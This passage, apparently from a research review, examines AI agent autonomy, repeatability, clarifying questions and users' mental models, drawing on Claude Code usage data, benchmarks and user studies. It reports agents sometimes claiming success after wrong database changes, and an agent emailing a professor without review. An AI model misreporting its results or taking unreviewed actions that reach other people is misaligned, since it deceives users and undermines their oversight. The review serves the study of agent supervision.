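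Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to help decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Wu and colleagues tried the five levels in a pilot of their survey but dropped them because participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. Assigning a level is also complicated because an agent can be at several levels at once or move between them. The flight agent might search at level 5 and book at level 4, and a Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke.

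*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes finding an agent's level by first running it on test tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reaches that rate. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on the tasks. For example, a flight agent that never asks users which booking they mean could reach level 5 if most of the test users had only one.

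### Grading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, grade an agent by reading its code, without running it. They score two attributes of impact and three of oversight, each on three levels. The extremes are:

| | Attribute | Least autonomy | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Running any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine |
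| Oversight | Order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with no set end |
| Oversight | Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Oversight | Visibility | Explanations or dashboards for users | No logs |

A few settings determine much of an agent's autonomy. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, `human_input_mode` can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight received the most autonomous rating for actions, seven received it for human involvement, and all ten kept at least some logs. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall and 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was lower partly because developers add their own tools.

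Code inspection takes little effort and can reveal a risk before the agent acts. But it would probably put the flight agent's search and booking tools in the same middle category for actions, because both are ready-made tools for a specific purpose, even though only booking has irreversible effects. It can also show that a booking requires approval, but not whether anyone reads the approval request. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses how users and agents interact, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises this as its main objection to the method.

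### Anthropic's study of real use

Anthropic's study of February 2026 instead measured what people did, using millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code provided complete sessions, but almost entirely from programming. The public API covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link the tool calls into sessions, so it could only analyse 998,481 of them individually. Claude classified the records. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records to check the classifications, so they validated them on internal data where they could.

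Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because newcomers had doubled the number of users by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

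Turn duration rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the rise, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Duration is only a rough measure of autonomy, though. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent that waits half an hour for a test to finish makes no decisions in that time.

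As users gained experience with Claude, they approved everything automatically in more of their sessions, from about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions also rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

The study also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, Claude also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes the increase in questions as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so Claude could ask more often per turn without being any better at recognising which decisions need a question.

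Claude also sorted the stops and interruptions by reason. The commonest were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
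| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. The flight agent's booking would be one of these, so averages over all calls may not reflect how people supervise bookings.

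### Later measurements

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, supports some of these findings and complicates others. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile 55 minutes. But Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had found, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. Which side stops the work more often may therefore depend on the users, their tasks and how researchers count a stop.

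Baumann and colleagues also found that, after a turn ended, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. Counting interruptions alone would miss most of these responses.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports still longer runs in spring 2026, with a 99.9th percentile of about 94 minutes. It credits the newer Claude Opus 4.7 with longer turns, but its chart shows the older Opus 4.6 holding at 70–100 minutes and Opus 4.7 settling at about 90 after an early spike. Jellyfish also found little human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, partly because it counts a turn as ended whenever the user steps in, so a closely supervised session can't contain many long turns.

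### Better supervision or less checking

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change of strategy, from approving each step as new users do to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users supervise better because they save their attention for the moments that need it. They may instead have grown tired of prompts and stopped checking.

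The rise in interruptions supports the first reading less than it seems to. Anthropic reports averages for each level of experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve everything. Some could be watching closely while others have walked away. The most experienced group is also unusual. The analysis covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. And a new user can stop the agent by rejecting a call, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections.

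A high rate of interruption doesn't always mean good supervision, because a better agent needs fewer corrections, even from a user who watches every step. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Wu and colleagues tested whether people who grant more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards, and found no sign that they do. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval of seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of 110 comparisons linked greater autonomy to greater use of safeguards. These are correlations between self-reports, but they are consistent with the experiment in which testers missed more dangerous commands as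 a session went on.

Users still supervise their agents, though. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and they push back on a large share of finished work. This is most likely because experienced users check individual calls less and concentrate on the direction of the work and its results. That suits programming, where they can test the result and usually restore an earlier version, but it suits the flight agent only until it books a flight. It would be sensible to approve the agent's searches automatically and require the user's approval for every booking. Users are also less likely to approve by reflex when they see one prompt per trip than when they see fifty in an afternoon.

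## What tool calls and questions do to predictability

An agent can be predictable in three ways. It is bounded if someone can list in advance everything it could do, foreseeable if the user can tell what it will actually do, and repeatable if the same request gives the same result twice. A fixed script is usually all three. An agent that chooses its own tool calls can still be bounded, but it is less foreseeable and less repeatable. For example, if the harness requires the user's approval for every booking, the agent can't change the flight on its own, but the user still can't tell which flight it will propose or whether the same request would lead to the same proposal tomorrow.

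Researchers use the word "predictability" differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call repeatability "consistency" and reserve "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

### What a list of tools rules out

Suppose the flight agent's user has two bookings, four flights leave on Friday, and the harness allows no other date. A booking call can then make one of only eight changes. The agent may choose the wrong one, but it can't cancel the return trip or email the user's employer. The developer can work out the worst case before anyone uses the agent.

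Tool calls also leave a structured record. After a mistake, the log contains the booking reference the model chose and the search results it had at the time.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks. In their travel domain, the agent has 10 tools that change records and 28 that only read them. The test environment logs every call and checks the final state of the database. In about a tenth of failed attempts, on average, the agent made a change that the tool accepted but that left the wrong result, and it sometimes reported success anyway. A tool list therefore limits the kinds of damage an agent can do, and the log helps people find the damage, but neither prevents a wrong choice.

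A command shell removes most of the limit on what an agent can do, because it runs any command the model writes. An agent with a shell and a network connection could email the employer or cancel the return trip even if its other tools don't allow it. The limits then have to come from the sandbox and the account's permissions.

The log also becomes less informative, because a command doesn't necessarily reveal its effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They had a model review an agent's earlier attempts at desktop tasks and write a plan for the next ones, which made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable as the agent. They suspect this was because Claude preferred to solve tasks with code, making changes that the reviewing model struggled to detect.

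### Which steps the agent will take

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of τ-bench's airline tasks and each question in GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and working with files. They scored the similarity between runs in two ways. The first score compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. The second is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. On both scores, 1 means a perfect match.

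Suppose the flight agent had separate tools for looking up bookings and timetables. In one run it checks the bookings, then the timetable, then books a flight. In another it checks the timetable first, then the bookings, then books a flight. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so the order scores 0.33.

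From run to run, agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they took than in the order they took them in. In Princeton's online table of these results, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most consistent agent scored 0.88 for the mix and 0.79 for the order. Neither score gives extra weight to whether the agent asks a question before or after booking, which matters a great deal to the user, while the order of two searches hardly matters.

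An agent's steps depend on its harness as well as its model, so knowing the model isn't enough to predict them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. In Claude Code, models made 59% more tool calls than their own average across harnesses, and OpenAI's three models made 144–184% more. The extra calls didn't bring better results, as models passed 42.9% of attempts in Claude Code and about 45% in each of the other four harnesses.

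### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). Raising that to 99% would require each step to be 99.95% reliable. The flight agent's three calls, at 99% each, would all succeed 97% of the time, which is one reason to keep tasks short.

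The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent can repair a failed search by trying again, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Errors can also cluster, as when the agent picks the wrong trip at the start and every later step is wrong too. For the same average error rate per step, clustered errors ruin fewer tasks than scattered ones.

Agents don't always repair their errors. In about 80% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the main problem was that the agent hadn't recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Their travel tasks take about nine actions on average, and the best model, GPT-5.4, completed 68% of attempts. If the steps were independent, each action would succeed about 96% of the time, and the remaining 4% chance of failure would add up over nine actions to failure in about a third of attempts.

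### Success in every run

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task each time, and the runs are independent, it solves the task in eight runs out of eight only 43% of the time. τ-bench made this a standard measure, called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ runs. If an agent succeeds in $c_x$ of $n$ runs on task $x$, the estimate is

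$$\text{pass}^k=\operatorname*{mean}_x\ \frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs, pass^3 is $56/120$, or 47%.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers of the original τ-bench have marked it as out of date, and its successors have corrected tasks and new domains such as telecoms and banking. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% for single attempts at the telecoms tasks. If an agent had that chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all eight of its attempts at a task about 95% of the time.

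Other benchmarks are still hard enough to show large differences. The table shows results for the business tasks of Li and colleagues, the everyday tasks of Koc and colleagues, and *E-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate real products through tools. The last column shows what the every-run score would be if all tasks were equally hard for the agent and runs were independent.

| Tasks | Model | Runs | Success in one run | Success in every run | If all tasks were equally hard |
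|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Business | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | Below 0.01% |
| Business | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | Below 0.01% |
| Everyday | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Product | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 40.2% |

The models do far better than the last column because their failures concentrate on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved almost half of the business tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 was 9 percentage points behind it in single runs but 30 points behind in the share of tasks solved every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it can do most of them but can't be relied on for many. Even apart from Claude Opus 5's higher average, a user should find it easier to learn what to delegate to it than to the other two.

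An average score can also hide changes in individual results. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 353 of 400 spreadsheet tasks in Claude Code and 354 on a rerun. But across the study's three harnesses, a rerun changed the result of 15 to 23 tasks (3.8–5.8%). On a data-analysis benchmark, 14.0–17.3% of results changed.

Some of this variation comes from outside the agent. Koc and colleagues used a language model to judge most tasks. When it judged the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Their grading is also strict. In one task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant for a dinner, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name all the required sources. Li and colleagues avoid a judge's inconsistency on most tasks by checking the database with code, but their simulated user may word its replies differently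 in each run.

An agent that always fails is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone doesn't make an agent good. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. In Princeton's table, an agent with 32% accuracy scores 0.69 and one with 81% accuracy scores 0.65. Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability.

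A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the likeliest one. Rabanser and colleagues used zero wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied between runs. Rounding errors depend on how a busy server groups its calculations, and one different token can change what the agent does next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also controlled the grouping, for three small models. The rate of success in all three runs rose for two of the models but fell from 22% to 17% for the third.

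Small changes to an agent's environment or instructions can also affect its results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-run success fell from 61% to 56%. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A user who types "put me on Friday's flight" may therefore get a different result from one who types "move my flight to Friday".

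### What a question changes

Suppose "move my flight to Friday" has three readings: the user could mean Thursday's trip, Monday's trip or both. If the agent picks these with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two runs choose the same reading with probability

$$0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46.$$

Two runs of an agent may interpret an ambiguous request differently. Once the user has answered a question about what they meant, both runs work from the same reading. An agent that always picked the likeliest reading would be just as repeatable, but if users mean that reading 60% of the time, it would be wrong the other 40%.

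The agent gets the full benefit of asking only if it asks every time. If the user means Thursday's trip and the agent asks in only half of its runs, it chooses Thursday's trip with probability 0.8, and two runs agree about 67% of the time. Models differ greatly in how often they ask, and the decision to stop can vary between runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents the same analytical tasks three times. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra got each task right either all three times or not at all. GLM-5.3-Flash was inconsistent on those tasks and more consistent on the ones where it should have continued.

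Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, to make the criteria for success explicit, and measured how much the clearer instructions helped.

| Model | Original, one run | Original, three of three | Clarified, one run | Clarified, three of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
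| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

All three models improved, but much of the gain came from succeeding more often rather than varying less. The gap between the two scores narrowed only from 12 to 11 points for GPT-5, and it widened for Kimi. Even with clear instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once in three runs on 42% of the tasks, so ambiguity is only one cause of the variation. The agents also didn't ask for the clarifications themselves. The researchers took them from the tasks' grading scripts, which are probably more precise than a typical user's answer.

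As in HiL-Bench, some ambiguities appear only once the work has started, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had a simulated user explain what was wrong after each failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times. These explanations helped more than extra attempts alone. GPT-5's three-run success rose to 63%, compared with 56% when it learned only that it had failed. For Kimi, the figures were 63% and 50%.

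Questions make the result more repeatable but the agent's behaviour harder to predict. Unlike a script, the flight agent asks which trip to move only if it finds two, and the user may have left by then. If someone leaves ten jobs to run overnight and each has an independent 10% chance of raising a question, the chance that at least one will be waiting for an answer in the morning is 65%. A rule in the harness that requires approval before every booking is easier to plan around, since the user knows what will trigger it. No rule can make clarifying questions that predictable, because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will find.

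### Needless tool calls

An agent may also search when it already knows the answer. A needless search usually does little harm, but it takes time, may cost money and adds a step that can fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, cutting a task from 20 steps to 12 would raise the chance that every step succeeds from 82% to 89%. Two studies from May 2026 examined how well models decide whether they need a tool.

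In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 test environments with tasks ranging from trivial to impossible without a tool. In one environment, for example, the model has to name the capital of France in an easy task and give facts about invented places in a hard one. Without special instructions, the models overused their tools, with Llama-3.3-70B making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

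Telling the models that tools were expensive cut calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and accuracy fell most on the hard ones. Some models did badly when asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

Sun and colleagues then recorded each model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the prompt and before it had written anything. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these states to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. It still scored 83–96% within each difficulty level, which suggests it had learned more than to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The hidden state therefore contains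 information about whether a tool is needed, but this doesn't establish that models "know" when to call one.

Sun and colleagues used the signal by having the software write the first sentence of the model's response. If the probe predicted that the task needed no tool, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began with a statement that a tool was necessary. Averaged over six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The sentence only partly worked on the Llama models, so for them the software had to force the format of a direct answer or a tool call. The probe makes a separate prediction for each task, whereas a tool-choice setting forbids or forces calls throughout.

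Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguished whether a model needs help from whether a tool would help it. They had seven models answer questions without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. When GPT-OSS-120B had to search the web for facts about people, places and other entities, its answers improved in 44% of the cases where it had needed help and got worse in 32% of the cases where it had already done well.

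GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Making the best choice for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.94 and meant searching on 39% of them. GPT-5.5 searched on 32%, which is about as often as it should have, but it often searched on the wrong questions.

Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. For most of the models, the classifier predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the model's own statements did. When the number of calls was limited, using the classifier to decide when to make them usually improved the results, though Mistral's score on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a call would improve the answer was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well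 the model uses it. Neither study included an ask tool, so neither tested whether a hidden state also encodes that only the user has the answer.

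## What users come to believe the system can do

A user needs some idea of what an agent can do to predict what it will do. The buttons on an airline's website suggest what the site can do. If there is a button for choosing seats, the site can probably change a seat. The flight agent's text box looks the same whether the agent has three tools or three hundred, and it accepts requests that none of those tools can carry out.

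Users can therefore make two mistakes. They may expect the agent to do something it has no tool for, such as moving a hotel reservation along with the flight. Or they may never request something the agent could do, such as comparing fares across the whole week. The agent can correct the first mistake by replying that it can't change hotel reservations. The second can last much longer, because a user who never makes the request never gets a reply that would correct them.

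### What a text box leaves out

Interface researchers often use Donald Norman's distinction between the gulf of execution, the difficulty of working out how to make a system do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of interpreting what it did. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since there are no menus to learn, but create a third gulf. Before typing anything, people have to envision what the model could do for them. They may not know which tasks it can accomplish (the capability gap), how to instruct it (the instruction gap) or what output to expect (the intentionality gap).

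The argument is theoretical and concerns models that generate text, such as a toast for a friend's retirement. Tools probably widen the capability gap. An agent's abilities depend on its tools and on the permissions of the user's account, so users can learn little from one product about another that runs on the same model.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026) draws on an older distinction between two kinds of mental model, or idea a person has of a system. A functional model covers what the system is useful for, and a structural model covers how it works. A user of the flight agent can manage with little structural knowledge, but it helps to know that bookings take effect at once. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) found that people's expectations of a dialogue system significantly affected how they used it, and that adapting the system to those expectations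 made conversations succeed more often. The system in that study was not a tool-calling agent.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025). The researchers watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two agents that can control a web browser. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

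Participants both underestimated and overestimated what the agent could do. One thought they would have to supply source material for the slides, and was pleasantly surprised when the agent did the research. Another expected Operator to make the slides within its own interface, which it couldn't do. Some tried to lead the agent through the task one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole job. Others wrote very long first prompts because they thought everything depended on the first prompt. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling".

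People nevertheless liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 90.6 for slides. A high usability score doesn't mean that users understand the agent. Shome and colleagues don't report how many people had each misunderstanding. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, so some of the details may be out of date.

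When the interface doesn't tell people what an agent can do, they experiment. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system of that name, in which users and agents plan and carry out web tasks together. In a study with 12 participants, eight included requests they weren't sure it could handle, to find out whether it could. This is a sensible way to learn about a search tool, but it is riskier with an agent that can change things. If a user asks the flight agent to move the return trip only to see whether it can, the agent may move it.

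### What users can learn from each event

Once the agent starts working, its user has more to go on. The events in this table all give the user some correct information, but each also invites a wrong conclusion:

| What the user sees | What they can correctly conclude | What they may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tools | The agent can search, book and ask | The booking tool can also choose a seat |
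| A displayed tool call | The agent has requested this action | The action succeeded |
| An approval request | This booking will wait for a yes | Every serious action will wait for a yes |
| A proposed plan | The agent intends to take these steps | The agent has the tools for every step |
| A question with options | The agent wants this information | The agent can carry out any of the options |

A blank text box doesn't show users what an agent can do. Listing the agent's tools is the most direct remedy, but it works only if the tools are narrow. Anthropic counts about 20 tools in Claude Code. One of them is a shell, which can run other programs, so users couldn't learn the agent's limits from the tools' names.

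Displayed calls help users who understand them. In the study by Shome and colleagues, agents sometimes unexpectedly made slides by writing code, which left one participant feeling shut out of the process. Others found it hard to pick out the important steps from the minor ones in the logs. Users who notice a problem don't always correct it. One user in *Magentic-UI* realised that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but decided to trust the result anyway.

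Users also draw conclusions from the actions a system takes without asking them. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, runs those that never are without asking, and has a language model judge the rest. Half of the 12 participants thought it didn't need to ask before adding items to a shopping cart. One participant felt confident leaving several tasks to run because "a lot of safeguards have been implemented". This confidence is justified only if the model judges the possibly irreversible actions correctly, and users don't see when it decides not to ask.

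### Expecting the agent to stop

People may also expect safeguards that don't exist. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. One task was emailing a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it to the student first.

On a scale from 1 to 5, students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged having told the agent to send the email after writing it, but still thought a guardrail should have stopped it until a person had reviewed the text.

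Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which occurs when the agent competently does something the user wouldn't have authorised. They argue that the students weren't complaining about quality. This is probably mostly right, but the email also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so quality may have played some part. The survey also asked students to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites objections.

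The students knew that the agent could send email, since that was the task, but they were mistaken about when it would stop. They apparently expected it to let them look at a message before it was sent, as email programs do. Airline websites also show a summary before payment, so someone who types "move my flight to Friday" may well expect to see one.

Students were much more relaxed about the assignment, although Pochampally and colleagues had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. Although the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, the result fits the idea that people want to approve actions that reach someone else and can't be undone, but are happy to receive advice without approving it first.

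### What a question implies

When an agent asks "Which calendar shall I update?", the user learns that it can update calendars. This corrects the second kind of mistake for a user who had never thought to ask it to do so. Similarly, if the agent asks which of two trips to move, the user learns that it can read their bookings.

An agent can ask about things it can't do. A flight agent whose booking tool has no argument for a seat could still call its ask tool with "Window or aisle?" and two options. The harness checks the form of the question but not whether the agent can act on the answers. A user who picks "window" will reasonably expect a window seat. Options can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. A user asked whether to move Thursday's trip or Monday's might not realise that the agent could move both.

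Users can also easily misread an agent's requests for help. Operator had a "Take Over" button that let the user control its browser, and during the slide task it repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides. Shome and colleagues found that some users thought it was asking them to make the slides. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". A message such as "Sign in, and I'll then make the slides" would have made clear what users had to do and what the agent would do next.

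Users also notice when an agent asks nothing. One participant trusted the holiday planner less because it hadn't asked how many beds or what view they wanted. In the *Magentic-UI* study, five of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Questions could plausibly change people's estimates of what an agent can do, but these studies didn't test that.

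### Whether people can judge a plan

A plan might give users an accurate picture of what an agent can do, because it describes the agent's actions in advance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, supervise its execution, do both or do neither. They also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

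He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a worse one. Calibrated trust averaged 0.50. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 across the groups for the three tasks with good plans, but from 0.03 to 0.27 for the three with flawed plans, because people trusted most of the plans. Based on the published figures, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted good and flawed ones at the same rate, 87%.

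This measure is somewhat harsh. In the credit card task, the plan was imperfect, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without intervention, so trusting it was not unreasonable. A currency task gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never completed the task correctly unless someone edited the plan. Even so, 80–89% of participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

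The plan would look fine to anyone who only checked that it mentioned both transactions. To spot the flaw, participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the agent turned steps into actions. Even when participants could edit the plan, only 10–13% of attempts ended correctly. Editing also lowered the average quality of plans that were already correct, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

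The agent could fail even when the plan was correct. In a task about a trip to Japan, it often chose the wrong itinerary when carrying out the plan. It succeeded in 3–6% of cases without supervision and 22–23% with it. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether it had done the task correctly (a correlation of −0.20).

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model, and a current one would make far fewer of these errors. People may still find it hard to judge a plausible plan, particularly when they work outside their own field. Claude Code's users do reject many of its plans, but they are mostly programmers reading about their own projects. In the *Magentic-UI* study, one participant admitted to being lenient about plans because they lacked an exact mental model of the system.

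Being able to edit a plan can also lead users to overestimate their control. Seven of the 12 participants in that study often edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't adopt their changes.

### Learning what to delegate

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a document editor for scientists, lets users divide the work more finely. The agent proposes a plan, and the user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. Users can also correct the result of one step before the next starts. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and a chat interface on open questions from their own projects.

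Participants rated how easily they could steer each system towards something helpful, giving Cocoa a median score of 4 out of 5 and the chat interface 3. Nobody scored Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly, so the benefit was more control rather than noticeably better results. Participants spent 34% of the session passively reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with chat.

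Most participants in the laboratory assigned every step to the agent, including the ones Cocoa had suggested they do themselves. Some were curious about how the agent would do, and others were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more of the steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, writing and the main research ideas. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to participants being more familiar with what the agent could do.

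The explanation is plausible, but a one-week study of seven volunteers can't establish it, and people may guard their own projects more closely than a laboratory exercise. Cocoa's agent also worked mainly on finding and summarising papers, where a bad step does little harm. Still, the result suggests that people can learn what an agent can do without delegating more to it, unlike Claude Code's users, who approve more automatically as they gain experience.

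### When the agent describes its own abilities

A user who is unsure what an agent can do may ask it. The answer can be wrong, because the model's information comes only from its training and from what the harness includes in its prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Code couldn't explain some of its own features, such as what a slash command (a typed shortcut) did or how to connect an outside server that offers tools.

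Anthropic did not add the explanations to every prompt, because users rarely asked such questions and the extra text would have interfered with Claude's main job of writing code. It instead gave Claude a link to the documentation. This worked, but Claude loaded long passages to find one-sentence answers. Anthropic then created the Claude Code Guide, a subagent that searches the documentation separately and returns only the answer. Anthropic says Claude can still get confused about how to set itself up, and gives no figures for how often the guide is right.

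The flight agent has an easier task, since the model can describe its tools from their definitions, but it doesn't automatically receive the harness's rules. If the harness blocks bookings above a certain price, the agent may offer to make one and then fail. Developers could avoid this by including the current limits in the prompt.

Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, describe a similar gap in chat programs. The model usually receives the current conversation but not information about the rest of the application, such as its settings, features and the user's earlier chats, so it may be unable to answer "How do I attach a file?" They propose giving the model access in stages, starting with explanations of features, then letting it read settings, search old messages and make changes that the user confirms. They have built a prototype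 and outlined how to test whether such access helps users.

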